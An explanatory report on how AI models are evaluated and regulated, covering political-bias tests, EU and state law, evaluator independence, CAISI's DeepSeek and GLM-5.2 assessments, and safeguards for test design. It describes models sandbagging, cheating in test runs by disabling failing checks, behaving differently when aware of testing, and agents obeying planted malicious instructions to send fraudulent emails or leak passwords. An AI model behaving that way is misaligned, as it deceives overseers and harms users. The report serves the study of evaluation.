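Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. If a test is unstable, vendors can choose which result to report. For example, a vendor could run the Political Compass Test with ten different introductions and report the result closest to the centre.

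Testing a model's answers also can't fully establish whether a vendor has complied. The neutrality principle says developers must not "intentionally" build partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Tests can reveal a slant, but not whether the developer intended it. The model's standing instructions and training records are better evidence of intent, but they too are optional.

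#### From guidance to contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, tried to write the principles into a standard contract clause. Its March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma", according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Under that draft, a contractor that lost its contract for breaking the principles might also have had to pay to take the system out of service. GSA published a revised draft in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

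The final clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, is much milder. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that GSA removed most references to the principles. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks, and the government may evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert, saw the changes as a sign that the original requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

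The Pentagon kept the principles, and its guidance of 20 October gives buyers three contract templates, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* adds that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer may violate the principles. They are a material part of the contract, which a vendor could lose if it refuses to correct a violation. Buyers can ask about a vendor's evaluations, but neither account mentions a required test.

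This procedure starts with an individual answer, which is weak evidence of a slant. If one in 1,000 of a model's political answers favoured the left and one in 1,000 favoured the right, a department that received 100,000 such answers would see about 100 of each. An official who looked for only one kind could collect dozens of examples from a model that was balanced overall. To find out whether an answer was typical, the department would have to repeat the prompt many times and ask the equivalent question from the other side.

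The government has a good reason not to name a test in the rules yet. If it had required the Political Compass Test, vendors would have trained their models to answer its 62 statements, with little effect on what the models write elsewhere. But without an agreed test or pass mark, a vendor can't know in advance whether its model complies, and an agency has little to rely on if a vendor disputes its judgement. One official could then accept a slanted model because of its paperwork, while another might reject a balanced one over a single answer.

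### Two companies' definitions of political bias

Shortly before the budget office issued its guidance, two large developers published their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* appeared in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* followed in November. Both tests use free text instead of questionnaires, which avoids the forced choices that Röttger and colleagues criticised, but they define bias differently.

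| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics, from neutral to strongly partisan | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics, with the same request from opposing sides |
| What counts as bias | Any of five faults, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side | Mainly a difference in quality or engagement between the two answers |
| Main grader | An OpenAI model | A Claude model |
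| Reported result | About 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models | Even-handed answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94% of pairs |

The same behaviour could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model answers angry left-wing and right-wing users with equally angry speeches for their own side. Anthropic's comparison could rate the pair as even-handed, because both users got the same treatment. OpenAI's test would mark both answers down, because escalating a user's political language is one of the five faults it checks for. An agency that wanted calm, factual answers would prefer OpenAI's definition, while one that needed help drafting speeches for politicians of both parties might prefer Anthropic's.

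OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of all answers were political, up to 1% of political answers could show bias under this estimate, which is a more useful figure for a buyer.

Each company used one of its own models as the main grader, and that grader may share the slant of the model it assesses. Anthropic partly addressed this by repeating the grading with GPT-5, which gave broadly similar results for even-handedness, and by releasing the test for others to run. Anthropic also scored competitors' models, and published results in which Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) did better than Claude, so it probably didn't design the test only to flatter its own product. GPT-5 scored 89%, but this doesn't show that it is more biased than Claude by OpenAI's definition.

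A buyer can avoid part of the disagreement by asking a narrower question, as Röttger and colleagues recommend. Vought accepts in his memorandum that the importance of each principle depends on the job, and that truthfulness will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. An agency that wanted a model to draft replies to the public could write pairs of letters from opposing sides of the issues it handles, then have people of different political views grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. It could announce the pass mark before vendors submitted their bids.

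## What do laws ask of tests, and who carries them out?

US purchasing rules on political bias don't name a test that vendors must run. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

### What the EU demands of a test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models. Because the duty depends largely on the amount of computing rather than on a test score, a developer can't escape it by testing its model badly. But computing is a rough measure of risk, because a better training method could produce a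 dangerous model with less of it.

Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. It doesn't list the tests, and most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't, including Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show compliance in some other way.

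The Code's safety chapter requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It also requires evaluations to have internal validity (the set-up soundly supports the result), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (a repeat gives consistent results). A coding benchmark that rejects correct fixes would lack internal validity, and a safety test in which models behave differently than in real use would lack external validity.

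The Code also asks evaluators to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to elicit a model's capabilities, and to reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. Project Naptime later raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the hacking benchmark from 5% to 100%, so a developer could hardly have met this standard with the original score.

However, "state of the art" only means the best available method, so a developer could meet that standard and still not know whether its model was dangerous. METR, for example, ran out of tasks hard enough to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The Code partly allows for this by asking developers to leave a safety margin for evaluation errors. But developers define the level of risk they consider acceptable, and then justify it in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

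The Commission can challenge that justification. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The power to test matters most because it means the Commission doesn't have to accept a developer's score. The Commission can test when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Most cases will therefore start with evidence the developer chose.

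### How much do public benchmarks cover?

If that evidence consisted only of well-known public benchmarks, it would miss most of what the Code covers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the Code's list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. The benchmarks included BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects.

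Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then had three language models label the same sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched the experts' most closely. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It then labelled the whole collection, and could put one question in several categories.

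| What the Code asks about | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Stating false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to help with cyberattacks | 31 |
| Ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 |

The large numbers in the table overstate how much these risks are tested. Gemini counted an ordinary exam question as a test of false statements because a wrong answer would be false. The researchers then counted false statements as part of harmful manipulation, which is why that risk has 88.2% of all questions. Loss of control had 844 questions, but 813 of them were about misalignment with human values, and most of those were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

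MMLU also inflates the total. Developers score models on about 14,000 of its questions, but the study's figure of 115,700 matches the full download, which includes nearly 100,000 practice questions.

The very small numbers are uncertain for a different reason. If only 17 questions in the collection concern weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the comparison with the experts can't measure how well Gemini recognises such questions. MMLU has a section on virology, and a less strict judge might have counted more of its questions as concerning weapons. The zeros are more believable, because a quiz question can hardly test whether an agent would hide its actions from the people supervising it.

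That also limits what the study shows about developers. Under the Code, developers aren't expected to rely on quizzes. Its examples of suitable methods include agent tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, and it calls for open-ended testing to find behaviour nobody predicted. Tests of these kinds exist for some categories that scored zero in the study. Google DeepMind has tested whether Gemini can evade oversight, and METR measures abilities relevant to AI research.

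The choice of benchmarks also made the gap look wider. The researchers left out coding benchmarks as irrelevant to safety, although OpenAI had used one to rate its models' autonomy. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although their own survey lists OpenAI and Anthropic as using them. Prandi and colleagues therefore go beyond their evidence when they suggest that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous abilities. Their more careful conclusion, that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own, is well supported. An official who receives a report with dozens of benchmark scores should ask which of the four risks each score measures.

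### Disclosure in California and New York

Two American states rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. Anthropic found the worst behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview during internal use.

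New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat violation. These fines are small for companies that earn billions, and far below the EU's maximum.

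Neither law specifies how good a test has to be. To comply with its framework, a developer has to run the tests it promised, even if they are weak. Skipping some of a stricter set would break the framework, which could encourage developers to promise less. SB 53 does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that knowingly presented a badly elicited score as proof of safety could violate this ban. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would usually cover honest errors such as unnoticed contamination or a poor scaffold.

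Disclosure still helps outsiders find such errors, as the reviews of Anthropic's staff survey and DeepMind's safety case show. Summaries help less because they can leave out the prompts, the number of attempts and the range of possible scores.

### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Developers run most of these tests themselves. They have the best access to their models and the strongest reasons to want them to pass. Outside evaluators can offset this conflict of interest only if they are free to report a failure. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, they often work under contract to the company whose model they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly, says some have told her they are cautious because they want the companies "to let us back in".

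Even an evaluator that doesn't lie could be influenced to drop a test that tends to cause trouble, or to choose the milder of two defensible wordings. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers wouldn't know about such an arrangement if a report left it out.

Developers also decide how much evaluators can see. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI promote independent evaluation but can limit evaluators' access and stop using their services. In the same report, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor illustrates why access matters with an agent that books a flight. An evaluator who checks only whether the booking is correct may conclude that the agent did well. The evaluator needs the record of every step to discover that the agent made a serious mistake along the way.

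In autumn 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for common standards. They want companies to choose evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want each company to give several outside groups the same access as its own safety staff. A company would then find it harder to punish one evaluator for reporting a fault, because the others could report it too.

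But a choice of evaluators can also weaken a test. Suppose that each of three evaluators has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous model, and that their errors are independent. A developer that has to accept the first verdict gets a wrong pass 20% of the time. If it can try all three and publish only the best result, the chance of a wrong pass rises to

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

If it has to publish all three results, the chance that nobody raises an alarm falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%. The number of evaluators therefore matters less than who decides which reports the public sees.

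#### California's new laws and the White House Accord

California has begun to regulate evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which establishes standards for "independent verification organisations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. A buyer can learn from a registry who did an audit, but not whether the audit was good. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should define an adequate audit and whether it should require evaluators to be embedded in the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

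Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits that exist only to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment because the law requires it, and that assessors may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. New York City's experience with its hiring law shows that legal requirements also need enforcement.

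The main federal commitment is voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported at the time in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press. An external auditor could find faults that a company's own staff missed, but if the company selects and pays the auditor, the accord doesn't address the conflict of interest that worries Bauer-Kahan.

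### Should private verifiers decide?

One proposal would turn evaluators into something close to private regulators. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version of it in 2023, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, has promoted a similar one. The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private organisations to certify that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would have to get certified and would receive partial protection from some lawsuits. An organisation that certified unsafe systems could lose its licence.

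Tests go out of date quickly, as SWE-bench Verified did, and under this arrangement private firms might replace them faster than a legislature could amend a law. Verifiers would compete to develop better tests. Freedman also argues that the arrangement would separate the facts about a model from the political decision about what to do with it.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects the competition to have the opposite effect. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an agency would not give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor, so honest agencies lost business immediately. Penalties for lenient ratings came only years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. The agencies also had government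 certification, as the AI verifiers would.

Accounting firms have similarly weak incentives to be strict. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. Suppose a lenient AI verifier keeps a client worth $2 million a year, with a 5% chance each year of being caught and fined $745,000. The expected fine is about $37,000 a year. Only losing its licence or reputation would give the verifier a financial reason to be strict. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited. But Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few are left.

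He adds that customers may not demand strict verification. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code, since they would suffer in a fire. But much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it, so some buyers may prefer a system with more features from a developer with a lenient verifier.

The comparison explains why a verifier's independence depends on who chooses it, but it doesn't fully support Scholl's claim that a market of auditors will always put speed and cost first. Lenders and investors still rely on financial audits, even though audits have failed badly at times. Hadfield and Clark would also let verifiers impose meaningful penalties on developers, which Fathom's version leaves out. Without such penalties, a verifier that objects can only withhold its certificate, which means giving up its own income.

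If a verifier wrongly passes a dangerous model, the protection from lawsuits may make it harder for the people the model harms to get compensation. A government could reduce this problem by withdrawing the protection when a developer has hidden evidence or rejected a stricter verifier's verdict.

#### A clearinghouse to assign the evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so that developers would not choose their own evaluators. Fees from developers that opt in would fund the system, including support for new auditing firms that want to enter the market. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money for evaluators, an idea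 that Anthropic has endorsed.

In the example with three evaluators, assigning one to the developer would keep the chance of a wrong pass at 20%, because the developer could no longer look for the most lenient evaluator. An evaluator would also have less to fear from an honest report if its next assignment didn't depend on the developer. But assignment wouldn't lower the 20%, and accreditation can improve the tests only if the people who set the standards know what a good test looks like. For hidden objectives, some researchers doubt that any test of behaviour is good enough.

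Scholl notes that random assignment was part of the solution discussed for credit ratings, but that it would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. This objection is weaker against the federation's plan than against Fathom's, because the clearinghouse could pay for research on tests separately. The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness, because a developer that expected a bad result could stay out unless the law or its customers required certification.

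The federation also expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies more vulnerable to partisan influence, which is one reason it wants private firms to do the audits. Yet its proposed clearinghouse would be a federal body that decides which firms could work and where. An administration that wanted easy audits could pressure that one body instead of every evaluator.

The federation supports its case by comparing AI with cars, drugs and aircraft. The comparison with cars is less helpful than it seems, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles. The government checks some of them and crash-tests others for its safety ratings. Self-testing can work for cars because outsiders can buy the same car and repeat the test. The equivalent for AI would be a government tester with access to the released product, good tests of its own and permission to publish the results.

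### What the government found in DeepSeek

The United States has such a tester, CAISSI, which was called CAISI until 2026. Its best-known report examined DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anybody can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

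The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The clearest difference was in safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In a simulated office, the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords.

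These results matter to a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot or let an agent read its email. They matter less for assessing the danger from criminals, who can remove the safeguards from any model they can download, whichever country it comes from. The 12-fold figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%.

Two of the other findings are weaker. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, but it based this on a single American model that performed about as well at a 35% lower average cost. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 model in May 2026, NIST reported that V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. That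 is useful, but the test covered only one government's claims, so it can't show how a model handles another's.

#### How officials used the report

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models, all from DeepSeek, so its results couldn't show how foreign models in general, including those from France or Canada, would compare with American ones. The report was good evidence that businesses should not give those DeepSeek models access to sensitive systems without extra protection.

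Hartford objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI's report contains no evidence of malicious code, hidden back doors or data theft in the models. This doesn't refute the security results, because an agent that obeys instructions planted by an attacker can leak a password even if the model has no back door. But the objection does matter to anyone who reads the report as proof that DeepSeek spies on its users, because CAISI didn't show that.

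Extending the DeepSeek results to all Chinese models would be risky. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company had released in June. The model also refused most malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI had it develop working attacks as an agent. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A ban on Chinese models because of their susceptibility to hijacking would have wrongly excluded GLM-5.2, but a buyer worried about biology would have had reason for caution.

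The GLM-5.2 report also shows how an independent tester can check a developer's claims. Z.ai claimed that its model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the model on PortBench, its own private benchmark, which models can't have memorised. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a gap well beyond the stated margins of about 4 points each. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 also scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on this benchmark.

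CAISI disclosed that it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but reached the American models through their developers' services, and that it left those services' filters on when testing safeguards. Those tests therefore compared GLM-5.2 without a developer's filters to American models with them. This is the right comparison for someone who will download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, but CAISI warned that people who use the model through Z.ai's own service might see different results.

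### A tester that stopped publishing

Before the GLM-5.2 report appeared, the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials behind the instruction.

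The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gives much of the testing to security agencies. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote in a letter to the White House that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking skill and decide how capable a model has to be before special rules apply. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd supported the agencies' role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He cited CAISI's DeepSeek findings as research that had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

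There were earlier signs of tension. In April, the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment. In May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give CAISI access to new models before release. Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Journal's sources attributed the removal to White House officials.

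CAISI continued to publish assessments for a while after the June instruction. In July it released the GLM-5.2 assessment and, later that month, a joint report with the UK's institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both reports were mainly about Chinese models, though they included scores for some American ones. By 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, was complaining to the Commerce Department that CAISI's results "are no longer being published".

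In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the same story, so it isn't separate confirmation. The officials' account is consistent with an earlier report by the news site The Information, which Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed in October. It said that three senior officials at the centre would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

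None of these accounts shows that anyone changed a test result. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings to suit the technology industry, falsely reassuring the public about American models. Pressure could also produce false alarms if officials wanted a reason to keep out a foreign competitor. Supporters of the move say a centre closer to the president could gain influence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

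Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help other people do the same, and security agencies may use tests based on classified information. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August without disclosing the document or its measures. If the threshold were wrong, or the tests used a poor scaffold, only people with access could discover it.

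Officials could withhold the dangerous details and still publish most of what outsiders need. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gave scores with margins of error, described its private benchmarks without releasing the questions, and specified which safeguards were switched on. It also disclosed that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tended to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and limits on computing. A reader could use that information to judge how far to trust a low score, without learning how to carry out an attack.

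## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what would each catch?

Outsiders can find a test's mistakes only if its makers publish enough detail, and somebody may act on the score before outsiders find them. Evaluators have therefore proposed ways to prevent errors or catch them earlier. Each proposal works only against particular errors, so a developer that adopts just one remains exposed to the others.

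| Safeguard | Error it could catch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | A score that means something else | Two developers with different ideas of "harmlessness" |
| Check automated graders against experts | Wrong marks | Apparent sabotage in the UK institute's tests |
| Test long conversations | Failures that build up gradually | A dangerous request split into small steps |
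| Count needless refusals | Good scores from unhelpful models | BBQ's perfect score without answers |
| Repeat runs and report uncertainty | Differences due to chance | Two scores for one model on Chatbot Arena |
| Read transcripts | Cheating and broken tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
| Keep the questions secret | Memorised answers | SWE-bench Verified |
| State which result would change the decision | Conclusions that no result could change | OpenAI's "on the cusp" verdict on biology |
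| Plant known faults | Too much faith in a test | A test that catches 60% of dangerous models instead of 95% |
| Compare predictions with real use | Behaviour that differs outside tests | Warnings that models ignored more often in tests |

### Designing the test

An evaluator first has to decide what a good answer is. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines the basic question of a safety evaluation as whether the model did the right thing with a given input. That can be hard to judge. Someone asking about the right dose of a drug may mean no harm, but a wrong answer could still injure them. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wants measurement specialists and subject experts to design tests together. The specialists would decide how to sample and score the answers, while the experts would identify realistic dangers and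 define a good response.

Based on their review, Bean and colleagues recommend eight steps for benchmark makers: defining what they are measuring, measuring only that, choosing representative tasks, acknowledging the limits of reused material, preparing for contamination, comparing models statistically, analysing the errors, and justifying the claim that the benchmark is valid.

The second recommendation would help with benchmarks that require answers in a particular format. An evaluator could ask each question with and without the format, and the difference in scores would show how many marks the model lost because of formatting rather than lack of knowledge.

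The review is good evidence that these faults are common, but it doesn't show that benchmarks which follow all eight recommendations predict real behaviour better. A precise definition also doesn't help if it describes the wrong thing, such as knowledge of chemistry when the concern is uplift.

#### Checking the grader

Many tests use a language model to mark answers because people can't mark tens of thousands of them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare the grading model's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. It is the first guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union.

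Even a fairly accurate grader can badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 2.9% of all answers, nearly three times the true rate. If p is the true rate, s the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

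flagged share = ps + (1 − p)f

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Evaluators can use the second formula to work back from 2.9% to 1%, but they need to know f precisely. If they thought f was 2.5% instead of 2%, they would estimate a harmful rate of about 0.4%. To measure an f of 2% to within one percentage point, experts would have to mark about 750 harmless answers.

Human review can be worth the effort, as it kept the UK institute from reporting false cases of sabotage. But reviewers can't correct errors they share with the grader, and their judgments are less useful as a standard where experts disagree.

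#### Longer conversations and needless refusals

People often extract harmful information from a model gradually. Anthropic warns that a model which handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Suppose a user escalates over five messages, and the model's chance of giving in rises from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. A test that used only the first message would record a failure rate of 1%, but the user would succeed in 28% of conversations:

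1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84) ≈ 0.28

Evaluators using a fixed script would still underestimate what a person could get a model to do by changing tactics after each answer. They can instead have another model play the user, though Anthropic's investigator model struggled with very long sessions.

Anthropic also recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused every conversation about suicide or self-harm, for example, would leave a person in crisis without support or a way to reach human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that could enable harm.

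Evaluators who report both failure rates still have to decide how much each matters. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a model that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests will refuse about ten of them for every malicious request it receives. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the malicious user could have done with the answer. A regulator might accept it for questions about dangerous viruses but not for questions about household medicines.

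### Running the test

Evaluators usually try several prompts and settings to elicit a model's full ability. If they do this on the same questions used for the final score, they will tend to keep a prompt that happens to suit those questions, and the score will be too high. NAAIMES considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring two to five questions by hand, then tuning the prompts on 70–80% of the benchmark, and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score.

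Reserving only some of the questions for the final score increases sampling error. If Scale kept a quarter of DualChem's 600 questions for the final score, the margin of error on a result of 67% would grow from just under 4 points to about 7.5. The network treats its percentages for dividing the questions as a rule of thumb, because the number of questions in each set matters more than the proportion.

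Repeated runs reduce another kind of chance error, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Some variation remains even at the setting called temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. With n questions and k runs of each, the standard error is

SE = √((B + W/k) / n)

where B measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and W how much its results vary on the same question. Suppose there are 100 questions, B is 0.15 and W is 0.10. The 95% margin is about 10 points after one run and about 8 after ten. A thousand runs would reduce it only to 7.6, because the evaluators would still have just 100 questions. They would then do better to spend their money on more questions.

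#### Reading what the model did

An average score can look normal even when a test has gone wrong. Evaluators who read the transcripts may find that a model searched for the answers online, disabled a check that it was failing, or misunderstood the instructions. The network recommends reading failed and unusual runs in particular. But runs in which a model cheats are often scored as passes, so evaluators also need to read some successful runs. If a model cheated in 3% of its successful runs, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those runs.

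Language models can scan transcripts when there are too many for people to read, as long as evaluators check the scanner against human labels. Neither people nor scanners can find reasoning that a model doesn't write down, such as awareness that it is being tested.

Evaluators may also be unable to tell from transcripts that they were testing a degraded copy of the model. For example, a company that runs the model may store its weights less precisely to save computing power, which can lower the score. The network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, but this works only if the developer's own tests were sound.

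#### Secret questions

Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training models on them. In July 2026, NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates models with sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov. Models have scored lower on new problems similar to those in GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, which suggests that this protection matters.

However, keeping a benchmark secret also hides its mistakes. Outsiders could find faulty checks in SWE-bench Pro because much of it was public. If a secret benchmark rejected correct answers, only the people who held it could find out. They could reduce this problem by letting independent experts inspect the questions in confidence.

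Using secret questions can also expose them to a model's developer, because an evaluator who tests the model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there. The two therefore need to agree on what the developer may keep. Secrecy doesn't prevent sandbagging, because a model can recognise that a question is part of a test even if it hasn't seen the question before.

### Reporting the result

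A sound test can still mislead people if the report leaves out what they need to interpret it. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, covers what developers should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, including the number of questions, the elicitation methods, the uncertainty of the score and a human score for comparison. Developers should also describe the results that would have changed their conclusion.

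Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 seems not to meet that last requirement, as Mowshowitz's question about the CB-2 threshold suggests. Anthropic could, for instance, have announced beforehand that two plans scoring 7 out of 10 for feasibility would count as crossing the threshold. Readers would then know that the best score, 3, was far below the cutoff, and Anthropic would find it harder to move the cutoff after a score of 7. Readers would still have to judge whether 7 was a sensible choice.

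The same card's figures on evaluation awareness are hard to use. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 or more means Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness to a concrete choice or action. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

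That objection matters because the 43% figure could be harmless or serious. If awareness of being tested stopped all the model's bad behaviour, and the model never mistook real use for a test, its rate of bad behaviour in real use would be about 1.75 times the rate in tests (1 / 0.57). If awareness changed nothing, the two rates would be equal. Anthropic could narrow this range by suppressing the model's awareness, as it did with Mythos Preview, and publishing how much each kind of bad behaviour changed.

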